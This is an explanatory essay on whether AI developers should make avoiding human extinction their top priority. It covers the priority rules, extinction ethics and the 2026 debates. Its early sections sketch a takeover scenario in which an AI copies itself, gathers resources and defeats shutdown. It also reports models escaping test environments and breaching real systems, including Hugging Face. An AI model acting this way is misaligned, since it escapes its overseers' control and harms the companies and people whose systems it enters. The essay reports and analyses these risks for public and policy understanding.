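# Whether AI developers should make avoiding human extinction their top priority

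## The question and where it comes from

At several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), some staff, including chief executives, say the technology could cause human extinction. The same companies also want to make money, advance science, bring the benefits of AI to their users and prevent much smaller harms. These aims can conflict with caution. The question is whether AI developers should rank avoiding human extinction above all of them.

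### Who builds frontier AI, and how it could cause extinction

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are frontier developers. All four attended a White House meeting in August 2026 where AI companies agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the US government review frontier models (Fortune, 2026). SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, and several Chinese companies compete with them. A model is a very large set of numbers that computers adjust during months of training on text, code and images, until the model can write, program and reason. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to work as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Some developers hope to build superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly everything.

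Extinction could follow if people lost control of such a system. Developers train a model and then test how it behaves, rather than writing its goals line by line, so it can end up with aims that nobody chose. If it were also better than people at hacking and planning, it could copy itself to computers that its developer does not own, acquire money and equipment, and defeat attempts to switch it off. People would then survive only if its aims happened to allow it. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), researchers worry most about recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can improve itself, because progress would then speed up and the systems would become much harder to predict or control. A far less serious version of the problem has already occurred. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in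 the summer of 2026, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments meant to contain them and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

People could also misuse an AI system that does exactly what they tell it. The usual example is a biological weapon. Making one has so far required trained specialists and a laboratory, but an AI system that supplied the expertise would let many more people try. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) quotes a list of dangers from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, that includes bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. A disease that killed nine in ten people would be the worst event in history but would still leave about 800 million alive. To cause extinction, a weapon would have to reach isolated populations as well,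 and a disease cannot search for survivors as a hostile AI system could.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and alignment

Human extinction means the death of every human being, with no human descendants left. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, such as a lasting loss of control over its future.

An existential catastrophe can happen without extinction. Suppose a small group uses AI to take power and then relies on AI for its police, its army and most of its workforce. Unlike earlier dictators, the group would not depend on soldiers and workers who could refuse to cooperate, so its rule might never end. In that case everyone would be alive, and perhaps well fed, but no later generation could change how it lived.

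Whether the priority is avoiding extinction or avoiding existential catastrophe more broadly affects what a developer should do. Placing all frontier AI under one heavily guarded authority might make it less likely that anyone loses control of a model, but more likely that a few people rule permanently. A company that put only avoiding extinction first would have a reason to accept that tradeoff, while one that put avoiding existential catastrophe first would have to compare the two dangers.

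Public statements often group extinction with other very bad outcomes. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, found the phrase grimly funny and asked what could be similarly bad. One answer is permanent rule by a few, although living under tyranny is arguably better than not living. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cites a 2022 poll of machine learning researchers that also asked about extinction and similarly severe outcomes together, so its figures do not measure the chance of extinction alone.

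Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is watching it. Success would remove much of the danger of losing control of AI, but it would do little against misuse, because a system aligned with a user who intends murder would help that user commit it. Developers need other safeguards against misuse, such as training models to refuse certain requests.

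Work on alignment and these safeguards is part of safety research, which is meant to make AI systems less dangerous, while capabilities research is meant to make them more capable. Some work does both. Developers began training models on people's ratings of their answers to make the models follow human wishes, and this also made chatbots good enough to sell. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions more often. Nolan, who reports the argument, adds that the consequences can be more severe when a powerful model does depart from those intentions. The overlap between safety and capabilities research also makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much of a company's effort goes into safety.

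### The 2023 statement

The best-known public declaration on the subject is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on May 30, 2023. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ..." such as pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence gives no probability or date for extinction and doesn't explain how it would happen. The center kept it short to make severe risks easier to discuss and to let experts see how many of their colleagues shared the concern.

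The statement carried weight because of who signed it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of three frontier developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Professors from Chinese universities, a member of the US Congress and Bill Gates also signed. Leaders of Meta had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

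The signatories agreed that preventing extinction should be "a global priority alongside" others, not that it should come first, though people sometimes cite the statement as if they had. Governments that treat pandemics as a priority still spend most of their money on other things. The signatories also addressed the world at large. Hendrycks said in the press release that the AI industry and governments both needed to confront the danger, and called for global action modeled on cooperation over nuclear weapons. Nobody who signed promised to give anything up, so an executive could sign and keep training larger models without contradiction, as the three who ran frontier developers did.

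### September 2026

The question became urgent on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilization, while Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly. He also suggested that preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, CTech reported.

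Coxon's evidence was mostly about what people in the companies believe and what competition may lead them to do. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what would come later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

Senior colleagues then publicly agreed with him, which had not happened after earlier resignations like his. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Marks, posting in a personal capacity, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Paul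 Christiano, a longstanding safety researcher outside the company, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

Critics answered that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would favor them as incumbents. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time. The charge is weak against Coxon, who left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he kept a stake in OpenAI. It is harder to dismiss for the companies' current employees.

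Coxon's posts passed 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew about 6 million. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes part of the difference to a public that had already turned against AI data centers, and part to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience proves little about whether the warning is true. The episode is good evidence that senior people at a frontier developer sincerely hold this fear, but much weaker evidence that the fear is correct.

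Politicians on both the left and the right raised concerns within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A former British Treasury minister called for a multilateral treaty on superintelligence. The European Commission asked for global rules (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wanted "cast-iron guarantees" of safety before it was too late.

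President Donald Trump took the opposite view. When a reporter asked him on September 10 whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any" (Business Standard, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026). He worried that the United States might lose its lead over China, which he put at about a year. Four days later he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president (Geo News, *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'*, 2026). By then Amodei had called on AI companies to slow development, and Altman and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, had backed him. China's minister of state security had also warned about AI that week, but he was concerned about foreign powers using it against China.

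### The argument in outline

The case for putting extinction first rests on four premises:

1. Human extinction would be worse than the other harms that developers could cause or prevent.
2. AI makes extinction likely enough to matter.
3. Developers can lower that likelihood.
4. What they would give up in doing so does not outweigh the reduction in risk.

The premises combine into a simple comparison. Let *L* stand for how bad extinction would be, Δ*p* for the amount by which a developer's choice lowers its probability, and *C* for all the downsides of that choice, including lost profit, delayed medicines and other harms left unprevented. The choice is worth making if Δ*p* × *L* is greater than *C*. With about eight billion people alive, a measure that cut the probability of extinction by one in ten thousand would save 800,000 lives in expectation, before counting anyone not yet born. The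 argument can therefore hold even if the probability of extinction is fairly small, but it fails if that probability is zero or so speculative that nobody should act on it. By using the word "hoax", Trump in effect denies that the danger is real at all.

Someone who accepts the danger can still reject the argument. If one company stops and a less careful rival builds the same system six months later, Δ*p* may be close to zero, or negative if stopping made matters worse. Coxon attributed this reasoning to his former colleagues at Anthropic. Others would point to *C*, since AI may save lives by speeding up medical research and some patients could die because of a long delay. Delay could also bring the strategic loss implied by Trump's remark about China. Benthall argues that AI is far more likely to cause mundane harms, which would compete with extinction for a developer's attention even if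 each is smaller.

There is also a gap between the four premises and the conclusion, because the comparison covers only one choice at a time. A developer might find that it favors a six-month delay but not a twenty-year one, because further delay adds less and less safety while its downsides keep growing. That developer could accept every premise for the shorter delay without believing that avoiding extinction comes before everything else. Whether the premises support a *top* priority therefore depends on how strict a ranking "top priority" implies.

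## What it means to put one goal first

A developer that calls preventing extinction its top priority could be following any of three rules, which permit different projects. Under absolute priority, no gain in another goal can justify any increase in extinction risk. A risk cap forbids any action whose estimated extinction risk exceeds a fixed level, but lets the developer pursue other goals below that level. Under weighted priority, preventing extinction counts for more than other goals, but they can still outweigh it.

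### The rules and an example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to go ahead with a project. Let *r* be the chance of extinction that the project adds, compared with dropping it, and let *G* be the good it does in other ways. As before, *L* stands for how bad extinction would be. The rules are then:

- Absolute priority: if *r* is above zero, drop the project, however large *G* is. Consider *G* only if *r* is exactly zero. If *r* is below zero, so that the project makes extinction less likely, go ahead at any price.
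- Risk cap: set a limit *t*. If *r* is above *t*, drop the project, however large *G* is. Otherwise decide on *G* alone.
- Weighted priority: go ahead if *G* is greater than *r* × *L*.

Philosophers call absolute priority lexical priority, a term that John Rawls made familiar in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The term comes from dictionaries, or lexicons, which order words by first letter and use the second letter only when the first letters match. Rawls ranked basic liberties above economic gains in this way, so a just state could not restrict free speech to make its citizens richer, however large the gain. The ranking spared him from balancing the two case by case. Rawls conceded that a lexical order could not be strictly correct in general, but offered it as a useful approximation under certain conditions.

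The table applies the rules to three imaginary projects in a world of 8.3 billion people. Expected deaths are 8.3 billion multiplied by the added chance that everyone dies. The last column measures both *G* and *L* in the lives of people now alive.

| Project | Lives saved | Added chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Absolute priority | Cap of 1 in a million | Weighting by lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
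| A | 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 830 | Forbids | Allows | Allows |
| B | 200,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 83,000 | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |
| C | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 million | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |

In expectation, Project B saves more than twice as many lives as it ends, but the cap forbids it because its risk is ten times the limit. Weighted priority can also be stricter than the cap. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive, perhaps because it also prevents all future generations, would use a larger *L*. If *L* were more than about 2.4 times as large, weighted priority would forbid B, and if it were more than about 120 times as large, it would also forbid A, which the cap allows.

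### Small risks

Absolute priority is the most literal reading of "top priority", but it would make almost every decision depend on tiny changes in the chance of extinction. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that almost any claim about the world has some probability above zero, given what a person knows. Hiring an engineer or releasing a tool that finds tumors, for example, could bring a developer money for a more dangerous model. The effect on the chance of extinction might be only one in a trillion, but under absolute priority it would still decide the choice. Lower goals would count only when two options carried exactly the same risk, which almost never happens.

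Stopping work does not avoid the problem, because a less careful rival might take the developer's place. Absolute priority therefore implies that the developer should pick whichever option carries the least risk, whether or not that means stopping, and even if the difference is too small to measure. Usually, nobody can tell which option that is. *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses a general form of this difficulty called the "problem of cluelessness", in which even mundane choices have so many long-term, indirect effects that working out their expected value seems impossible. Cluelessness is also a problem for weighted priority, but it is a worse one for absolute priority, because there the smallest difference in risk overrides everything else.

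The usual reply is that a developer can ignore tiny changes in risk, as people do when they drive to a shop without weighing the chance of a fatal crash. This is sensible, but it replaces absolute priority with a risk limit chosen by the developer, and lower goals count whenever the added risk is below that limit. Huemer also considers the opposite response, that the ban applies only when the harm is certain. Such a ban would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain.

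Caps also have a problem, because small risks add up. Eleven projects like A would each pass a cap of 1 in a million, but together they would add 1.1 in a million, which the cap forbids. Huemer uses criminal trials to illustrate the problem. Suppose it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. A court that demanded absolute certainty of guilt would never convict anyone. If courts accept anything less, each conviction may seem justified, but over many trials they will almost certainly punish some innocent people.

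A developer could instead apply the cap to its total risk over a year, or across everything it does. Whether it may take on a project would then depend on which projects it has already done. Several companies could also each stay below their own caps while the world's total risk rose well above any one company's cap.

Barrington (2022) describes another puzzle in *Deontological decision theory*. If some amount of good can outweigh a small risk of violating a duty, a larger amount should be able to outweigh a larger risk. But under a cap of 1 in a million on extinction risk, a good enough project can justify a risk of 0.9 in a million and no project can justify a risk of 1.1 in a million, a difference that nothing about extinction explains.

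A cap therefore looks arbitrary as an account of what matters, but it is easier to defend as a policy. A company that profits from a release has a motive to overestimate *G* and underestimate *r*. A fixed limit prevents it from using an inflated *G* to excuse a large risk, though the limit still depends on an honest estimate of *r*.

### Fanaticism

Weighted priority avoids these problems, but it can lead to fanaticism, where tiny chances of affecting enormous stakes decide everything. Suppose a safety measure has one chance in a trillion of preventing extinction. If *L* counts only the 8.3 billion people now alive, the measure is worth less than a hundredth of one life, which is less than any useful medicine. If *L* also counts ten quadrillion people who might live in the future, the measure is worth 10,000 lives. A developer should then choose it over a medicine that is certain to save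 9,000 people, although the measure will almost certainly achieve nothing. Assuming an even larger future population would justify measures that are even less likely to work.

Rejecting fanaticism isn't easy either. Imagine a developer that will always accept a 1% cut in its chance of success in return for saving ten times as many lives. Each trade looks reasonable, but after 3,000 of them, a developer that started out certain to succeed has less than a one in ten trillion chance of success. To avoid this, it has to refuse one of the trades, and no particular trade looks like the one to refuse. It could instead put an upper limit on *L* or ignore very small probabilities, but ignoring them brings back the difficulties of a cap.

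Fanaticism therefore affects weighted priority only when *L* is enormous and the probabilities are tiny. Absolute priority is fanatical whatever the size of *L*, because any chance of extinction overrides any amount of other good. Under a cap, risks below the limit don't count, but this also means a developer has no incentive to reduce them further. Fanaticism is a minor concern for a risk as large as Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. It is more serious when a developer justifies a large sacrifice by a change in risk too small for anyone to check.

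### Aims, resources and decision rights

Ranking one goal first determines which goal takes precedence when two conflict, but not how a company divides its money, computing power and staff. An airline can rank avoiding crashes above everything else and still spend more on fuel than on maintenance, because at some point hiring another mechanic prevents no more crashes. Similarly, a developer could rank human survival first and spend little on it if spending more would not reduce the risk, for example because it had already run every useful experiment it could think of. Under absolute priority, the developer may stop adding money only when the next dollar would not reduce the risk at all, while under weighted priority it may stop when that dollar would do more good elsewhere.

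A company can spend heavily on safety without ranking human survival first. OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards after its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. That is a large overhead, but a company that cared only about profit might also pay for it, because monitoring that catches a model hacking other companies helps protect OpenAI from lawsuits and lost customers.

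Ranking a company's goals does not settle who can stop a release. A company could adopt a strict ranking and still leave every release to an executive whose bonus depends on sales. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI about its restructuring, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would permit it. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, and its chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's own board.

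Using a veto also takes resources. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that wants OpenAI's nonprofit to keep real control over the company, cites Kolter's court testimony that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. But the committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that they had dedicated staff. Without dedicated staff, a committee may not learn about a danger in time to stop it.

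Anthropic gives the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its safety policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from the shareholders, must also approve, but only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

### What the texts support

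The wording closest to absolute priority comes from outside the companies. Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, writes that reducing the risk of extinction "ought to be an overriding priority" because all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. This is a good reason to make *L* very large, but it doesn't establish absolute priority. People have to stay alive to do anything else, yet they accept small risks of death to go swimming. Krueger also argues that measures short of an international ban would not reduce the risk "to an acceptable level", which fits a cap on risk better than a refusal to accept any.

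OpenAI's mission, as stated in its charter, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can act largely on its own and do most paid work better than people. The charter does not mention extinction. The mission implies survival, because an extinct humanity could not benefit, but it equally covers medicine and prosperity. OpenAI adds that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which places humanity above investors but does not place survival above humanity's other interests.

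One clause in the charter does put safety above OpenAI's own success. If a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. The promise covers only that situation, and OpenAI also commits in the charter to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. The charter fits weighted priority best, though OpenAI doesn't specify the weights.

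In 2016 and 2017, OpenAI told tax authorities that its mission was to help the world build "safe AI technology", free from any need to generate a financial return. Fortune (2026), which reviewed the filings, quotes the scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, who objects that neither the nonprofit's current mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, so it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it.

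OpenAI's agreement with California contains a much stricter ranking. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Delaware's attorney general secured the same commitment, according to Delaware News (2025). The commitment matters because OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* explains that Delaware law lets the board of such a company choose profit over that purpose.

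The commitment is stricter than absolute priority, which would still let profit break a tie. But it only ranks the mission as a whole above profit, and doesn't rank survival against the mission's other parts. If a risky model speeds up medical research, one director could vote to delay it and another to release it, and both could cite the benefit of humanity. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security".

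In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), writes in terms of weighted priority. He can imagine periods when the company has "to trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Empowerment here means giving users freedom and useful tools, and resilience means society's ability to withstand the risks of AI. He also wants to minimize both local and catastrophic harms, and to relax constraints as evidence accumulates.

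OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, is closer to a cap. It sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and, according to Not For Private Gain's summary, calls for OpenAI to stop developing a model further once it reaches the "critical" level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems and work out how to attack them, with little human direction. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards for release. The thresholds limit what a model can do without extra safeguards, whereas a true risk cap would limit the danger that remains once those safeguards are in place. Under the framework, someone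 still has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

Anthropic has moved from capping risk towards weighing it against benefits. Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, the company promised to pause development if it could not keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company aims to ensure that its models' benefits exceed their costs, and it must explain in regular reports whether those benefits justify the risks. The policy calls reducing the risks "a top priority", not *the* top priority. It also defines catastrophic risk more broadly than extinction, including the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

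Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, takes a similar view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but that good choices can make them very small, and he cites AI's great benefits as one reason not to pause. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that building AI safely was impossible. This sets a very high bar for stopping, because a developer could think safe AI possible and still consider its next model too dangerous.

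Anthropic's policy keeps something like a cap under certain conditions. If the company has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic promises to match their precautions and to delay until it does. When a less careful rival is close behind, neither promise applies, and Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

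## Why extinction might outweigh other harms

Under weighted priority, a developer's choices depend on *L*, the badness of extinction. Philosophers have offered three kinds of reason for setting *L* high: extinction would kill everyone alive, prevent all future generations, and permanently destroy what people have built and care about. These reasons can lead to values of *L* that differ by a factor of a million or more. The argument from future generations also may not favor the survival of humans in particular.

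### The deaths of everyone alive

Extinction would kill about 8.3 billion people. A 1% chance of extinction therefore means 83 million expected deaths, close to the higher estimates for the Second World War. A developer could rank a risk of that size above almost any other harm it might cause, even if it gave no weight to future generations.

Counting only deaths gives extinction no special status. A pandemic that killed 99% of people would be 99% as bad as extinction, and if it were twice as likely, preventing it should come first. The top goal would then be avoiding mass death, with extinction as the worst case.

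The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of dying out from the state of no longer existing. On what Torres calls equivalence views, only the process matters. If an AI persuaded everyone, by honest argument, to have no children, humanity would disappear within about 120 years, and nothing bad might have happened. On the same views, an AI that killed everyone would cause the worst possible catastrophe. On further-loss views, the state of no longer existing is also bad, and perhaps far worse than the deaths. Pro-extinctionists think a world without people would be better because nobody would suffer in it, but almost all of them oppose killing. David Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only through voluntary childlessness.

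Nearly everyone in this debate condemns an AI that kills everyone. They disagree about how much worse this would be than killing almost everyone. Torres largely accepts an equivalence view, but argues that dying out could be worse than the deaths alone, because people who knew it was happening could not console themselves that life would go on for others.

### Future generations

Derek Parfit gave the classic argument for a further loss in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most of the deaths come in the step from peace to 99%, which today would kill 8.2 billion people, while killing the rest would add only 83 million. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was much greater, because a surviving 1% could rebuild over some centuries and their descendants might flourish for a very long time.

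In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to establish the study of existential risk, estimated how many lives reducing that risk could save. The philosopher David Thorstad sets out Bostrom's arithmetic in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) before criticizing it. Suppose a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. If someone cuts the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, the expected gain is 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8, or a hundred million lives. Bostrom considers these assumptions conservative because they leave out settlements in space and people simulated on computers. Estimates that include both reach 10^58 lives.

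If *L* is 10^16 lives, extinction is about 1.2 million times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. Raising the chance of extinction by one in a million would then mean an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than the number of people on Earth, so even saving every living person could not justify it. With *L* that large, weighted priority rules out nearly everything that absolute priority does.

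### If every century is dangerous

Bostrom's sum assumes that a humanity that avoids catastrophe goes on to live for a billion years. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* examines what happens if the danger never goes away. Let *v* be the value of one century of human life, and *r* the chance of extinction in each century. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is then:

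*v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v* × (1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is 20%, the sum is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …, or four centuries. Removing only this century's risk makes it 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, or five centuries. A hundred years of perfect safety therefore adds only one expected century, because later dangers would probably end humanity soon afterwards.

In this model, surviving the present century is worth five expected centuries. If the population stayed at 8.3 billion and people lived to 80, that would be about 52 billion lives, so *L* would be about six times the number of people now alive instead of a million times. Weighted priority would then forbid Project B in the table above but allow Project A. A 1% chance of extinction would still mean an expected loss of more than 500 million lives. Thorstad's model therefore undermines the case for near-absolute priority but still gives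 extinction a great deal of weight.

Surprisingly, the model also implies that the more pessimistic we are about the risk in every century, the less it is worth to reduce this century's risk by a given amount. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth half a century if the risk is 2% in every century, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%. Assuming that life keeps improving raises the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. Suppose next century is twice as valuable as this one, the century after that is three times as valuable, and so on. Lowering this century's risk from 20% to 18% is then worth half a century. With no growth in value, even lowering the risk from 20% to 18% in every century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

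Thorstad also objects that Bostrom's reduction of one millionth of a percentage point is larger than it looks. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to bring the risk below about two in a million per century. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, estimate for this century. No developer can keep the risk that low for a billion years by making good decisions now.

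Reducing one extinction risk is worth less when other extinction risks are high. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that a $250 billion program against biological catastrophes would cost between $18 and $50 per year of life saved under one of their models. Thorstad redid the calculation assuming a total extinction risk of 20% per century and got $7,100 to $20,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health programs. By the same reasoning, someone who expects engineered pandemics or nuclear war to end humanity soon anyway should put a lower value on making AI safe.

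The main reply is that the danger may be temporary. Humanity has acquired the means to destroy itself but has not yet learned to manage them, and if it survives this "time of perils", the risk may become very low. On that assumption, Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%. The table shows the results in centuries of human life.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
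|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Reducing extinction risk has very large value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares humanity to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for that person to spend almost everything on surviving if the danger lasts only a weekend. But if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

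Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Pessimists think it is high because new technology is so destructive, and later technology should be even more destructive. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that as societies get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments that the danger is temporary, but he replies that technology, not consumption, drives most of the risk, and that each country would rather let others pay for safety.

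He sets aside the argument that matters most for AI developers, that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage every other risk. If so, surviving the arrival of superintelligence could be worth thousands of centuries of civilization, though an authority that strong could also rule badly forever.

### Whether future people count

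For the sake of argument, Bostrom and Thorstad both treat adding a happy life to the future as a gain, just as saving a life is. This is the total view in population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist. Many philosophers reject it. Jan Narveson argued in 1967 that people have no duty to keep the species going. He reasoned that a couple who decide not to have a child wrong nobody, because no child exists who could complain. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that extinction would be wrong only if it had bad effects on existing people that they had not chosen.

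On these views, *L* falls back to roughly the 8.3 billion deaths. But these views have a well-known difficulty. Most people think it is wrong to create a child who is certain to live in agony, even though that child does not exist when the parents decide. If miserable future lives count against having children and happy ones never count in favor, almost any future generation looks like a loss, because some of its members will be miserable. Anyone who rejects the total view has to explain this asymmetry or accept that conclusion.

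Other positions fall in between. Members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, debated the value of preventing extinction in an online *Discussion Thread* in March 2025. One participant wrote that extinction through falling birth rates would not be a great moral catastrophe. Another replied that each extra happy life might be worth less as more people have lived, though never nothing, and that people alive today want their families and cultures to continue. Either point in the reply would make *L* larger than the death toll but not astronomical.

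Other participants thought the future might be bad. If people treated digital minds the way they now treat farm animals, a larger civilization could contain far more suffering than the world does now. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering could then see human survival as harmful. One participant, asked why such a person should not try to cause extinction, answered that this would be hard to do without lying or killing. A developer who takes this view seriously should use a smaller *L* for future generations, but the view does not justify risking the lives of people alive today.

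### What nobody could repair

The remaining reason for a large *L* does not depend on the number of future people. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last. Much of what people value, including music, friendship, family celebrations and jokes, consists of things humans do, so it would end with humanity. Others point to unfinished projects, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, or to the possibility that humans are the only beings anywhere who can act for moral reasons. Someone who denies that creating happy people is good can still accept Scheffler's point, because it concerns what people alive today care about.

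Extinction would also be irreversible. After almost any other disaster, survivors can repair some of the damage and change their ways. This matters when a developer is unsure of its estimates. A developer that delays a safe model by mistake can release it later, but nobody could correct a mistake that caused extinction. If humanity survives, later generations may also better understand what would make the future good, and they can act on what they learn. This is an advantage only if they are likely to choose well, which several people in the 2025 debate doubted.

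These considerations justify giving extinction extra weight, but nobody has a convincing way to convert the loss of all music into a number of lives. Other harms are also irreversible, since every death is permanent for the person who dies and a permanent dictatorship would be irreversible for everyone. Irreversibility is therefore a better argument for putting existential catastrophe first than for singling out extinction.

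### Maxipok and better futures

Bostrom's own rule, which he calls maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people who want to do good impartially. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, and Guive Assadi argue against it in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They accept that the long-term future matters enormously, but think survival is only one way to improve it.

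In their main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1% chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that danger, but it would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, lowering the value of the future by 5%. If the future is worth 100 when humanity survives without this government, refusing the government has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, and accepting it has an expected value of 1 × 95 = 95. Under Maxipok, accepting the government is still the better choice, because it makes survival more likely and a 5% loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe.

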